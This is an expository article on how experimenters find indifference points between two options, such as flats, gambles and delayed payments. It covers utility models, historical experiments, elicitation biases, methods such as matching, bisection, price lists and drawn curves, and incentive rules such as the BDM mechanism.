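# Finding the point where a person is indifferent between two options, and using it to recover a model of their preferences

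## What an indifference point is and why experiments look for it first

In decision theory and experimental psychology, an indifference point is the level of one attribute at which a person finds two options equally good. An attribute is a feature on which options differ, such as the price of a flat, the delay before a payment arrives or the probability of winning a bet. To find the point, an experimenter describes two options to a subject and changes one attribute, holding the rest fixed, until the subject no longer prefers either option. Adjusting an option in this way is called equating, whatever procedure is used.

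Experimenters usually look for an indifference point to learn how much of one thing a subject will give up to get more of another, and to predict choices the subject has not made yet. An indifference point is a good place to start because it gives an equation about the subject's preferences, whereas an ordinary choice gives only an inequality.

### Preference, utility and models of choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent rates one thing above another. It differs from judging something good, which involves no comparison, and from claiming that one thing is better than another for everybody. Indifference is the corresponding relation of equal value. Logicians usually define both using a single relation, "at least as good as". An agent prefers A to B if A is at least as good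 as B and B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. Indifference is therefore a definite judgement, which is different from having no judgement. Someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda need not think the two losses equal.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and outcomes between which the subject is indifferent get the same number. Such a function exists only if the preferences are complete, meaning that the subject can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. In the simplest case only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 could be replaced by 10, 11 and 500. Saying that the step from A to B is as big as the step from C to D requires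 an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where the difference between 41 and 43 degrees is the same as the difference between 27 and 29.

A model of choice is a rule that uses the attributes of the options to predict which one the subject will pick. It typically contains a utility function of a fixed form, with a few unknown parameters that represent how much each attribute matters to the subject. Recovering the model means working out which parameter values would have produced the subject's answers. The experimenter assumes the form of the function, and a handful of answers may be too few to test that assumption.

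### Two flats

Suppose a subject is comparing two flats that are alike in everything except the commute and the monthly rent. Flat 1 has a 50-minute commute and costs £800. Flat 2 has a 20-minute commute and costs £X. A simple model is that each minute of commuting is as bad as paying some fixed sum, *w* pounds a month. The burden of a flat is then

burden = rent + *w* × minutes

and the subject takes the flat with the lower burden. (Utility is just the burden with a minus sign in front.) There is one parameter to recover, *w*.

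If X is £900 and the subject takes Flat 2, then 900 + 20*w* is less than 800 + 50*w*, so 30*w* is more than 100, and *w* is more than £3.33. The choice doesn't show how much more, so a minute might be worth £4 to this subject or £40. If the subject turns Flat 2 down at £1,100, the same arithmetic puts *w* below £10. More choices would narrow the range, but each one only adds a bound.

Now move X until the subject finds the two flats equally good, and suppose this happens at £1,000. Then

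1,000 + 20*w* = 800 + 50*w*

and *w* is 200/30, or £6.67. The model is complete, and it predicts the subject's choice at every other rent.

This depends on value being linear, meaning that each extra minute is equally bad and each extra pound matters equally. The single indifference cannot test that assumption, because some value of *w* would have fitted any rent above £800 that the subject named. Other models also fit it. For example, if the burden of commuting grows with the square of the time, so that burden = rent + *k* × minutes², then 1,000 + 400*k* = 800 + 2,500*k*, and a *k* of about 0.095 fits just as well.

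To tell the two models apart, the experimenter needs another indifference. She can describe a third flat with an 80-minute commute and ask what rent would make it as good as Flat 1. The linear model predicts £600. The squared model predicts about £429, because under it the last thirty minutes are much worse than the first. If the subject settles on £500, both models are wrong, and the experimenter needs a more flexible formula, perhaps one with an adjustable exponent on the minutes. That formula has two parameters, so the two indifferences are just enough to fix them, and testing it would take a third.

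For this subject, cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 20 makes up for a rise in rent from £800 to £1,000, no matter how they value time and money. The figure of £6.67 a minute, however, depends on the linear model.

Choosing between the flats is also easier than most real decisions, because they differ in only two ways. Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (2020), in *Even Swaps*, call having a single objective "a rare luxury". Their example, reproduced in Carnegie Mellon University's course slides *Making Decisions*, is a man called Alan who is choosing an office. His current office, the Pierpoint, has a 30-minute commute and costs $1,750 a month. Another, the Montana, has a 25-minute commute and costs $1,900. If Alan moves to the Montana, this doesn't show that each minute saved is worth at least $30 a month to him, because the Montana also has 250 more square feet, better office services and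 better access to customers, and any of these might have been the reason.

### Why reach indifference first

Experiments look for an indifference point first mainly because it gives more information than a single choice. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a choice task, in which a person picks one of two options, from a valuation task, in which the person gives a number that makes two options equal in value. Offering Flat 2 at £900 is a choice task, and asking what rent would make it as good as Flat 1 is a valuation task. The person can be asked for almost any quantity in either option. With gambles, a subject might state the sure sum that is as good as a 60% chance of winning 30 dollars (the gamble's certainty equivalent), or the probability at which a chance of winning 20 dollars is as good as that same gamble.

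A single indifference point implies answers to many choice questions. For example, someone who values a 50% chance of 30 dollars at less than 14 dollars should choose 14 dollars for sure over the gamble, and someone who values it at more should choose the gamble. Whether people's choices actually match their valuations is a contested empirical question.

An indifference also gives the experimenter a unit for measuring utility, which has no natural one. If a person is indifferent between the two flats, going from 50 minutes to 20 adds as much utility as going from £1,000 to £800, and the experimenter can measure other changes against either step. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made an equality of this kind the starting point for measuring beliefs and values together.

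An indifference point also gives experimenters a neutral baseline for testing whether something else affects a choice. Suppose they want to know whether a warning about crowded trains on Flat 2's line affects the subject. With Flat 2 at £900, the subject prefers it by a margin of £100 and will probably take it with or without the warning, so the warning could matter a good deal without changing the choice. At £1,000 the subject is indifferent, so even a small effect can tip the choice. This is why some experimenters first make two options equal and then ask subjects to choose between them.

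### Indifference curves and Thurstone's hats

On a graph with commuting time along the bottom and rent up the side, Flat 1 is a dot at 50 minutes and £800, and the equated Flat 2 is a dot at 20 minutes and £1,000. The line through these dots and every other combination the subject finds exactly as good is an indifference curve. On the linear model, the curve is straight and falls by £6.67 for each extra minute, passing through £600 at 80 minutes. On the squared model, it starts out nearly flat and drops more and more steeply. The slope at any point is the trade-off there, the rent cut that would make up for one more minute. The subject finds flats below the curve better than Flat 1 and flats above it worse.

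When both attributes are things people want more of, the better options lie above the indifference curve. The curve usually bulges towards the corner where both amounts are zero, because people will give up more of something when they have plenty of it. For example, someone with two pairs of shoes will give up several hats for another pair if they have sixteen hats, but not if they have only two.

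A subject has many such curves, one for each level of utility, like the contour lines on a map. The curves should not cross. If two did, the subject would find the combination at the crossing as good as everything on both curves, so everything on one would be as good as everything on the other, despite their different levels of utility. This assumes that indifference is transitive, which is not always true of real people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still strongly prefer the first to the last.

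At the start of the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto described a thought experiment for finding an indifference curve. A subject compares two bundles of goods, and someone keeps changing the second bundle until the subject can no longer choose between them. According to Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone was the first to try anything like this on a real subject, in an experiment he ran in 1930 and published in 1931. O'Donoghue and colleagues call it the original economic experiment.

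The idea came out of Thurstone's conversations with the economist Henry Schultz, a colleague at the University of Chicago. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalled that their thinking became clearer once they pictured a solid model, with the amounts of two commodities along its base and utility as its height. Horizontal slices through the model are indifference curves. Vertical slices should show Fechner's law, the psychologists' rule that a sensation grows with the logarithm of its cause, so each extra hat, for example, adds less satisfaction than the one before.

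Thurstone's subject was a research assistant in his laboratory who knew nothing about the theory. He presented her with a reference combination, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, and asked her to choose between it and each of more than 200 other combinations of hats and shoes, in random order. He marked the combinations she preferred to the reference with a plus and the others with a minus, then drew the curve that best separated the two groups. A few of her answers fell on the wrong side, and he discounted them to keep the curve regular. Pareto had imagined a subject who reaches a point of indifference and stops there, whereas Thurstone inferred the indifference curve from many stated preferences.

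The curve he fitted had the form

*k*₁ log *x*₁ + *k*₂ log *x*₂ = constant

where the *x*s are the amounts of the two goods and each *k* reflects how much the subject cares about that good. If the two *k*s happened to be equal, 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes would be as good as 4 hats and 16 pairs, or 16 hats and 4 pairs.

Thurstone tested his model on choices he had not used to fit it. He drew four curves for hats against shoes and four for hats against overcoats, and from these he estimated a *k* for each of the three goods. He used the *k*s to predict how the subject would trade shoes against overcoats. He then drew four curves for that pair, and Moscati describes the agreement as quite satisfactory. The flat example has only one equation, so it allows no such check. However, Thurstone published the results of only one subject, though he reported that several others had given similar ones,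 and the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman later found flaws in the statistics behind his *k*s.

Economists objected more to the fact that the subject was choosing between imaginary wardrobes. Wallis and Friedman insisted in 1942 that a proper experiment needs "actual reactions to actual stimuli", and they doubted that anyone could run one. For example, a child choosing between real portions of candy and ice cream would have to face the same offers day after day to produce a single data point, and the child's tastes would have changed by the time there were enough points for a curve.

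This was too pessimistic. In 1967 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda had seven students draw indifference curves for money against pens and for money against French pastries. The drawings had real consequences, because the students received one bundle of each kind at the end and had to eat the pastries on the spot. None of the pen curves crossed and all of them sloped downwards. The pastry curves turned upwards once a student had had enough pastry, and for three students they merged at one end, which transitive preferences do not allow. MacCrimmon and Toda blamed this on the difficulty of drawing very small differences.

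Real subjects also give different answers when asked the same question twice, a variation known as decision noise, so "equally good" needs a definition that allows for it. Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, define the indifference point as the point where a subject chooses each option half the time. They had 24 people choose repeatedly between pairs of milkshake bundles, each combining a fatty shake with a sugary one. On about a fifth of the trials, a pump delivered the chosen bundle into the subject's mouth. Measuring three indifference curves took 504 choices, or roughly 55 minutes. They had first excluded people who preferred one shake to the other by more than three to one, because equating the bundles for those people would have made the milkshakes hard to deliver and filled the subjects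 up too soon.

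## Choosing two options that can be made equal

Some pairs of options have no indifference point. The two flats have one because Flat 2 has the shorter commute and Flat 1 the lower rent, so raising Flat 2's rent can cancel the advantage of its location. In general, each option must be better than the other on at least one attribute. The subject must always want more of the attribute that the experimenter adjusts, or always want less of it. The experimenter must also be able to set that attribute to any value in a range wide enough to make up for the other differences.

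### When an indifference point exists

If one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute, the subject has nothing to trade off. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had students listen to unpleasant noises for points that counted towards their pay. In a typical hard choice, one six-second noise earned 0.15 points and a louder six-second noise earned 0.40. In an easy choice, the two noises were equally long and loud, but one earned 0.15 points and the other 0.13. An experimenter could equate the easy pair by raising 0.13 to 0.15, but the options would then be identical, and she would learn nothing about how much extra noise the subject will put up with for a point.

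Researchers can guarantee a trade-off by building it from the subject's own choice. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, had business students pick the better of two ski trips with the prices left out. The computer then set a price for the trip they had turned down, and the students named the price for their chosen trip that would make the two equally good. Because they had preferred the chosen trip before seeing prices, its price had to be higher.

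When a person likes a middle value of an attribute best, there can be two indifference points, or none. A subject who likes a short walk to work may prefer an apartment ten minutes from the office over one next door or one half an hour away, so two different commutes could make an apartment equal to the same alternative. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, avoided this in a problem about apartments by making the shortest commute 5 kilometres, far enough that nobody should want to live further out.

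The condition about gaps is called restricted solvability. It is the assumption that if a subject prefers Flat 2 at a low rent and refuses it at a high one, some rent in between makes the two flats equally good. If the landlord only sets rents in steps of £100, a subject whose indifference point is £1,050 will take Flat 2 at £1,000 and refuse it at £1,100. The experimenter then knows only that a minute is worth between £6.67 and £10. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2002), in *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs*, think this assumption is unlikely to hold for states of health described in words. They described back pain by what a person with it cannot do, and such a description can't be moved smoothly towards full health, so they adjusted the number of years the person would live.

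There may also be no available value that makes the two options equal. Suppose the subject who values a minute at £6.67 is asked what commute would make a £1,200 flat as good as Flat 1. The extra £400 is worth 60 minutes to her, but Flat 1's commute is only 50 minutes, so the answer would have to be minus ten. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) allows the answer "None" in such cases. One of its questions asks what price would make a car with a 400-kilometre range as good as a €30,000 car with a 200-kilometre range. Its two imaginary buyers answer €34,000 and €43,000. If the experimenter's list of prices stopped at €40,000, the second buyer would have no answer.

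A wider range doesn't help if the subject ranks one attribute above all others. Suppose a subject always takes the flat with the shorter commute, and compares rents only if the commutes are the same. This is called a lexicographic preference, because it works like alphabetical order. She prefers Flat 2 at £1,000, at £5,000 and at £50,000, so no rent makes the two flats equal. Adjusting the commute fails too. If Flat 2 costs £1,000 and the experimenter lengthens its commute, she still prefers it at 49 minutes, and at 49 minutes and 59 seconds. At 50 minutes the commutes are the same and she takes Flat 1 because it is £200 cheaper, so her preference reverses without her ever being indifferent.

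This subject's preferences are complete and transitive, but if time and money can vary continuously, no utility function can represent them. Each commuting time would need its own interval of the number line to rank the different rents, and the line cannot contain that many non-overlapping intervals.

Few people would stick to such a rule at £50,000 a month, but some come close to it over part of a range. Bleichrodt and Pinto cite a 1981 study by McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker in which people would not give up any time for better health when they had only a short time to live, but would when they had more years ahead.

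### What "equal" means

The experimenter also has to tell the subject in what respect the options should be equal. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, Slovic (1974) had 101 students equate ten pairs of options by standards that varied across pairs. The students made two college applicants equal in potential for success, two athletes equal in fitness, two television commercials equally annoying, and two gift packages equal in "value to you". In another experiment, the students filled in a baseball team's record so that the team and its rival were equally likely to finish ahead in the league.

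The point where two options are equal depends on what is counted as their value. One of Slovic's gift packages contained $10 in cash and a book of coupons worth $32, and the other contained $20 in cash and a smaller book of coupons. For the packages to have equal face value, the second book must be worth $22. But to a subject who would use only half of any coupons she got, the first package is worth $10 plus $16, or $26. The second book then needs to be worth only $6 to her, which is a face value of $12.

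Some standards for making two options equal don't measure preferences. A student who makes two teams equally likely to finish ahead is forecasting, and his answer shows how he thinks baseball works. He may still much prefer one of the teams. Two players can also be equally valuable to their teams while a fan would rather watch the one who hits more home runs. An experimenter who wants to predict what subjects will choose for themselves should ask them to make the options equally good for themselves.

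### Which attribute to leave open

In matching, the experimenter gives three of the four numbers and the subject fills in the last. It shouldn't matter which number is missing. A subject who says that £1,000 makes a flat with a 20-minute commute as good as Flat 1 should also say "20 minutes" when given the £1,000 and asked for the commute. This is an instance of procedure invariance, the assumption that different ways of asking reveal the same preference.

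In practice, Delquié (1993), in *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes*, found that the rate at which people exchange two attributes depends on which one they answer in. Earlier researchers had found that people's certainty equivalents disagreed with their answers when they filled in a probability instead, and had attributed this to how the questions framed the outcomes. Delquié controlled for framing and the bias remained. People give extra weight to the attribute they answer in, an effect known as scale compatibility.

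The effect also occurs in predictions. In *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave 77 students two facts about each of twelve large companies, its 1986 market value in dollars and its 1987 profit rank. Half of the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. The 1986 market value got 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions. Slovic and colleagues suggest two reasons. Converting between scales takes effort and causes errors, so an attribute on a different scale from the answer may have less influence. The form of the answer may also draw attention to the attribute that resembles it.

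Another possibility is that subjects start from the matching number and adjust it too little. To test this, Slovic and colleagues ran a version in which subjects did not have to produce a number. They saw pairs of history students, one with a better grade in another course and one with a better class rank. Of those predicting who would get the higher grade in history, 56% picked the student with the better grade in the other course, compared with 49% of those predicting who would get the higher rank. The effect was small but statistically significant, so insufficient adjustment is probably only part of the explanation.

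For gambles, a formula that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 shows what the extra weight does. Suppose a subject judges a gamble by

*t* × log(prize) + log(probability)

where *t* is the weight on money relative to probability. The experimenter asks what prize, at a 40% chance, would be as good as an 80% chance of $10. If *t* is 1 when the answer is in money, the subject says $20. The experimenter then asks what chance of $20 would be as good as the same 80% chance of $10. If *t* falls to 0.8 when the answer is a probability, the subject says 46%, not 40%. Neither answer is a slip, and the experimenter has no way of knowing from these two answers which value of *t* to use.

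Huber and colleagues could check people's answers because they set the true values themselves. They asked 80 business students to judge ski trips for a company and showed them bars representing how much the company cared about each of five attributes. In one training question, a trip with a 50% chance of good snow cost $300, and the students had to set the price that would make an otherwise identical trip with a 90% chance equally good for the company. The right answer was $570. In the main task, the students gave the attribute they had to fill in 46% more weight than the company did. If the other attributes lost weight in proportion, the answer to the training question would fall to about $435.

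The open attribute was always the most important one, but its importance alone doesn't explain the excess, because the same students gave it slightly too little weight when they chose between trips or rated them. The excess was about the same whether the open attribute was price, slope quality or waiting time at the lift, so it wasn't specific to money. A second study, with 60 students and more complicated values, found an excess of 23%. Apart from the excess, students' matches followed the company's values closely, though they found matching the hardest of the three tasks.

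If the extra weight were constant, the experimenter could subtract it. Bleichrodt and Pinto tested this with trade-offs between length of life and days of migraine, and between years unable to walk after a car accident and hours of pain. The extra weight appeared in three of their four tests, but in the fourth the bias was significant in the opposite direction. Only one participant showed the predicted pattern every time.

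Slovic divided his subjects into four groups and left a different number blank for each group. This stops the extra weight from always falling on the same attribute, but each individual's answer is still biased.

### Adjusting both attributes

*Bi-Matching* (Delquié, 1997) proposes that the subject change both attributes at the same time until the options are equal. In the flat example, she might move Flat 2 to a 26-minute commute and a rent of £960. The calculation is the same as before, since £160 more in rent buys 24 minutes, or £6.67 a minute. Because she adjusts both rent and time, neither should get all of the extra weight.

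Delquié compared bi-matching with ordinary matching and with choice in four studies, covering both lotteries and options without risk. The trade-offs from bi-matching fell between those from matching on the more important attribute and those from matching on the less important one, but closer to those from the more important attribute. Choices put even more weight on the more important attribute than bi-matching did. Bi-matching also seemed to reduce response error.

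Lower error is a clear advantage. The intermediate trade-offs are harder to interpret, because the subjects were expressing their own preferences, so there was no right answer to compare them with. The result is also closer to one of the two methods it is meant to balance.

Sun and colleagues took a similar approach but used separate questions. Their 336 participants weighed an apartment's rent, commute and distance from the shops. When participants adjusted their most important attribute to match improvements in the other two, the middle attribute got 27% of the total weight. When they adjusted the other attributes to match an improvement in the least important one, the middle attribute got 33%. Fitting both sets of answers together gave 30%. Sun and colleagues explain the gap by anchoring: participants start from an attribute's worst level and stop adjusting too soon, which makes a small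 change in that attribute look as good as a large change in another. Scale compatibility predicts the same pattern, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### The pull of the fixed option

Subjects often treat the fully described option as their current position and judge the other as a change from it. Their judgment is then affected by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.

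Bleichrodt and Pinto describe a client who says that 30 years in full health are as good as 40 years with a back injury. If the experimenter then fixes the 30 healthy years and asks how many years with the injury would be as good, the client should say 40. But a client who starts from the healthy option sees the injury as a loss, and may want 45 years to make up for it.

They tested this on 51 economics students in two sessions, two weeks apart. In the first session, students gave the number of healthy years that matched, for example, 13 years with back pain. In the second, each student saw their own answer and gave the number of years with back pain that matched it. On average, this number was higher than the one they had started with, as loss aversion predicts. The gap shrank as the lifespans got longer. Of the 42 students in the analysis, 13 showed loss aversion on all five questions,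 one showed the opposite on all five, and the other 28 were mixed.

Deparis, Mousseau and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences*, also asked questions forwards and then backwards. The two answers disagreed more when the subject had a larger difference to make up for, and when she had to make an option worse rather than better. An experimenter can therefore reduce the discrepancy by choosing options that are not too far apart and by starting the open attribute at a level the subject will want to improve. Slovic had a similar problem with his indifference curves, and excluded five of his 14 subjects because they overvalued the reference bundle so much.

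### Subjects who will not trade

Large differences can also make people unwilling to compare options. In the experiment in *When conflict induces the expression of incomplete preferences*, subjects who could call two options incomparable did so more often when the differences were large. Subjects without that choice reported indifference more often. Some people therefore report indifference when they are unwilling to compare the options, and an experimenter who treats those reports as equations will infer trade-offs that the subjects never made.

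Answers given out of fairness cause the same problem. Suppose an experimenter asks how many adults a medical programme would have to save to be as good as one that saves 10 children. A subject who answers "10" may value the two programmes equally. Or she may think it wrong to put different values on people's lives, and give equal numbers because that seems fair. Both cases produce the same equation, so the experimenter needs a check question to tell them apart.

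The simplest response is to drop subjects whose answers don't give a usable indifference point, but this can bias the results. Sun and colleagues recruited 440 people and kept 336. Of the others, 36 did not finish, and 68 gave values outside the permitted range or gave the same value throughout one part of the task. Sun and colleagues took such answers as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. That is probably right for many of the 68, but an attentive person might also answer outside the range if no value inside it made the two options equal.

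Bleichrodt and Pinto dropped students who broke the rule that more of a good thing is better, for example by saying that it would take more healthy years to equal a smaller number of years in pain. This left between 38 and 46 students for each group of questions. When they repeated the analysis leaving out only the offending answers, the results did not change significantly.

That check works for occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help with people who consistently refuse to trade, because they have no other answers to put back. Suppose 100 people are asked to equate the two flats, and 30 would not accept a longer commute at any saving in rent. The other 70 value a minute at £1 to £14, with five people at each whole pound, so their median is £7.50. If the experimenter counts the 30 as valuing a minute above £14, as their refusal implies, the median for all 100 is £10.50. She can do this without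 an exact figure for any of them, as long as she knows the direction in which they refused. Someone who would accept any commute to save a pound belongs at the low end of the list.

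## Searching for the indifference point

Experimenters have four common ways to find an indifference point. They can ask the subject to state it, or work it out from a series of choices, a list of choices on a single page, or a curve the subject draws. To compare these procedures, suppose an experimenter wants to know what sum today a subject would value as much as £100 in a year. The answer is £66, but the experimenter doesn't know this, and the subject may never have thought about it.

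### Asking for the number

In matching, the experimenter asks the subject what sum today would be as good as £100 in a year. If she says £66, the search is over after one question. The experimenter can then calculate her discount rate, which measures how quickly a payment loses value as it moves into the future. Psychologists usually use the hyperbolic model, in which

value today = amount / (1 + *k* × years)

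and *k* is the discount rate. Here 66 = 100 / (1 + *k*), so *k* is about 0.52, or 52% a year.

Slovic reports that MacCrimmon and Siu objected to matching in *Making Trade-Offs* (1974) because its questions are hard to answer and give subjects no motive to think carefully. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Donald Wehrung explain the difficulty in a chapter of Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977). Someone choosing between £60 today and £100 in a year only has to decide which she prefers. Someone asked to name the sum today that she values as much as £100 in a year must also come up with candidates. She might feel that she would take £80 but would rather wait than take £50, and keep trying sums until one feels right or she gets tired. If she stops early and says £70, her answer looks just as exact as if she had continued and settled on £66.

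### Bisection

In bisection, also known as the staircase method, the experimenter does the searching and the subject only has to choose. The experimenter offers a sum in the middle of the possible range and uses the answer to discard half of it. If the indifference point could be anywhere from £0 to £100, the search goes like this:

| Offer today | Subject's choice | Where the point must lie |
|---|---|---|
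| £50 | £100 in a year | £50 to £100 |
| £75 | £75 today | £50 to £75 |
| £62 | £100 in a year | £62 to £75 |
| £68 | £68 today | £62 to £68 |
| £65 | £100 in a year | £65 to £68 |

The experimenter would usually take the middle of the last interval, £66.50, as the indifference point. Each answer halves the interval, so after *n* answers

width = starting range / 2ⁿ

Five answers cut £100 to £3.13, or £3 here because the offers are in whole pounds. Seven answers would cut it to 78p.

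The number of questions needed depends on the starting range. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, compared $300 now with a larger sum later, using a staircase that ran from $200 to $15,000. The first question was therefore always $300 now or $7,600 in six months. Ten answers narrowed the range to about $14, but many of them gave little information about a typical subject. Someone who finds $350 in six months as good as $300 now would have to choose the later payment six times, at offers falling from $7,600 to $431, before seeing one too small to wait for. An experimenter can avoid this by splitting the range into equal ratios instead of equal dollar amounts. The first offer would then be about $1,732, the geometric mean of $200 and $15,000, and this subject's third offer would be $343.

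The procedure is efficient because the experimenter never goes back, but this also makes an early mistake permanent. Suppose the subject who values the later payment at £66 clicks on "£50 today" by accident. The experimenter now looks only between £0 and £50, so none of the subject's later answers can correct the mistake. She turns down £25, £37, £43 and £46, and the search ends with an interval of £46 to £50. This implies a discount rate of about 108%, more than double the true one.

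A mistake on question *n* moves the result by at most about the starting range divided by 2ⁿ, so a mistake on the first question can move it by £50 and a mistake on the fifth by only about £3. A subject whose true point is £52 might easily take the £50, but the search would then end just below £50, which is nearly right. Large errors come from subjects who misread the question or press the wrong button. One warning sign is that the subject makes the same choice every time after the first question, as she did here. Someone whose indifference point really was £49 would do the same, so the experimenter should offer the £50 again at the end.

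### Price lists

In a multiple price list, the subject sees all the offers at once. One column might list £100 in a year on every row, while the other runs from £10 today to £90 today in steps of £10. The subject chooses one option on each row. Our subject would wait on every row up to £60 and take the money today from £70 onwards, so her switch point lies between £60 and £70.

Lists are less efficient than bisection. Finding the point to the nearest pound would take 99 rows in a list but only seven questions by bisection. With a list, however, the experimenter can see some mistakes. If the subject takes £20 today but waits when the offer is £30, at least one of those answers is wrong, and the experimenter can ask her to go through the list again. Bisection never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one, so even someone answering at random would end up with a narrow interval.

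Small changes to a list can greatly change the values people give. In *Accurate Quality Elicitation in a Multi-attribute Choice Setting*, Im (2023) had the same subjects value consumer products using two lists. On one list, each row offered a choice between the product and a sum of money. For the other, subjects first received some money, and each row asked whether they would buy the product at a certain price. Values from the buying list were 35% lower on average, and more than 70% of subjects gave lower values on it.

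One possible reason is loss aversion, since subjects may treat the price as a loss. The experimenter also has to guess whether subjects think of the price separately from the money they have just received. Im shows mathematically that the product-or-money list needs fewer assumptions of this kind, so it better measures how much someone values a product. The buying list is still the natural way to find out how much they would pay for it.

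Price lists remain a standard tool. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) used them in *I Choose For You* to study how people choose on behalf of others. In some lists, subjects chose between money for themselves and a gamble or delayed payment for someone else. The switch point showed how much of their own money they would give up for the other person to receive the gamble or payment. The most common pattern was for subjects to be more cautious and more impatient when choosing for another person than for themselves.

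### Drawing the curve

Matching, bisection and price lists each find one point at a time. *The Experimental Determination of Indifference Curves* (MacCrimmon and Toda, 1969) presents a method that finds a whole indifference curve. The students who drew curves for pens and pastries in 1967 used this method.

The subject compares a reference bundle, say 10 pens and $5, with other bundles. Suppose she prefers 5 pens and $9. If she always wants more of both goods, she must also prefer every bundle with at least 5 pens and at least $9, so all of these go into the "accept" region. If she then turns down 15 pens and $3, every bundle with no more than 15 pens and no more than $3 goes into the "reject" region. The next question is about a bundle in neither region, such as 15 pens and $4, and either answer adds more bundles to one of the regions. Once the band between the regions is narrow, she draws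 her indifference curve inside it, through the reference bundle.

Thurstone needed more than 200 choices because he did not use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. Using them saves questions, but the saving depends on the subject always wanting more. If she accepts 4 pastries and $3, she should also accept 4 pastries and $4. The saving is smaller for pastries because most people eventually stop wanting another one, so she might not want 8 pastries and $3.

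MacCrimmon and Wehrung discuss other ways to choose the bundles. Keeping one good fixed and varying the other is easiest for subjects, but it gets boring, and bored subjects may not think hard about their answers. Varying both goods at once, for example by taking bundles from a circle around the reference bundle, is less boring but harder. MacCrimmon and Siu used circles and wrote an interactive computer program that extended the MacCrimmon-Toda method. They reported that the program's curves matched people's later choices "surprisingly well".

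A finished curve is useful because every pair of points on it is an equated pair. In Slovic's experiment with cigarettes and money, four points from each of four curves gave 24 equated pairs per subject. But drawing the curves is demanding. Slovic's subjects needed a year of college mathematics and practised on pens and money first, and he still had to exclude the five who overvalued the reference bundle. For some of these subjects, the rate of exchange between cigarettes and money depended on which of the two the reference bundle contained.

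The training can also affect the results. MacCrimmon and Toda explained to their students why crossing curves are contradictory and let them adjust their drawings. Moscati thinks there would otherwise have been more anomalies. Curves drawn after such a lesson are weak evidence that people's preferences are naturally consistent, though they may be a good record of what the students thought on reflection.

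### Making honest answers pay

So far the subject has had no reason to answer carefully, or even honestly. If the experimenter promised to buy the £100 payment from her at the price she named, she would do best to name a high price. Experimenters therefore use payment rules under which a false answer can only hurt her.

A well-known method comes from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*. The subject names the smallest sum she would accept today instead of £100 in a year. The experimenter then draws a random sum between £0 and £100. If the draw is at least as high as her figure, she gets the drawn sum today. Otherwise, she gets £100 in a year. Her figure therefore affects whether she sells, but not the price she gets.

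Suppose she names £80 instead of £66. This makes no difference if the draw is below £66 or above £80. But if the draw is £72, she keeps a payment worth £66 to her instead of receiving £72, so she loses £6. If she names £50 and the draw is £55, she sells for £11 less than the payment is worth to her. She can never gain by naming a false figure.

But the penalty for a small lie is tiny. If every sum from £0 to £100 is equally likely, naming £80 costs her 98p on average, because she loses only when the draw falls between £66 and £80, and then by £7 on average. Naming £71 costs her less than 13p. A subject who is unsure of her indifference point has little reason to work it out to within a few pounds.

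The BDM mechanism has the same logic as a price list. Im describes it as a list with a row for every possible sum, where the subject fills in all the rows at once by naming her switch point and a random draw picks the row that counts. Many people still find the rule hard to understand. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* also discusses research finding that the price people say they would pay changes with the range and likelihood of the random prices. In theory it should not, because an honest answer is best whatever the distribution.

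MacCrimmon and Toda used a similar incentive to get subjects to draw their curves accurately. After the subject had drawn a curve, they picked a bundle at random. She received that bundle if it fell in her accept region and the reference bundle if it fell in her reject region. Drawing the curve in the wrong place could never benefit her and could leave her with the bundle she liked less.

When subjects make a series of choices, experimenters usually pay out one of them, picked at random at the end. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this in 1954. Paying for every choice would make subjects richer as they went along, which could change their later answers. Paying for one works if subjects treat each question as though it were the only one.

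This fails in a bisection, because the subject's answers affect which offers come next. Suppose the experimenter will pay out one of the five choices in the table above. If the subject answers honestly, she takes the money on two questions, for £75 and £68, and chooses a later payment worth £66 to her on the other three, for an average of £68.20. Now suppose she understands how the search works and refuses £50, £75 and £87. The experimenter offers £93 and then £90, and she takes both. Her average is now £76.20, which is £8 more than she would get by answering honestly. The experimenter records an indifference point between £87 and £90, when it is really £66.

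*Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) credits Glenn Harrison with raising this problem in 1986. Some experimenters get around it by having a computer program choose questions in a way too complicated for subjects to exploit. But subjects then have to trust that answering honestly is in their interest.

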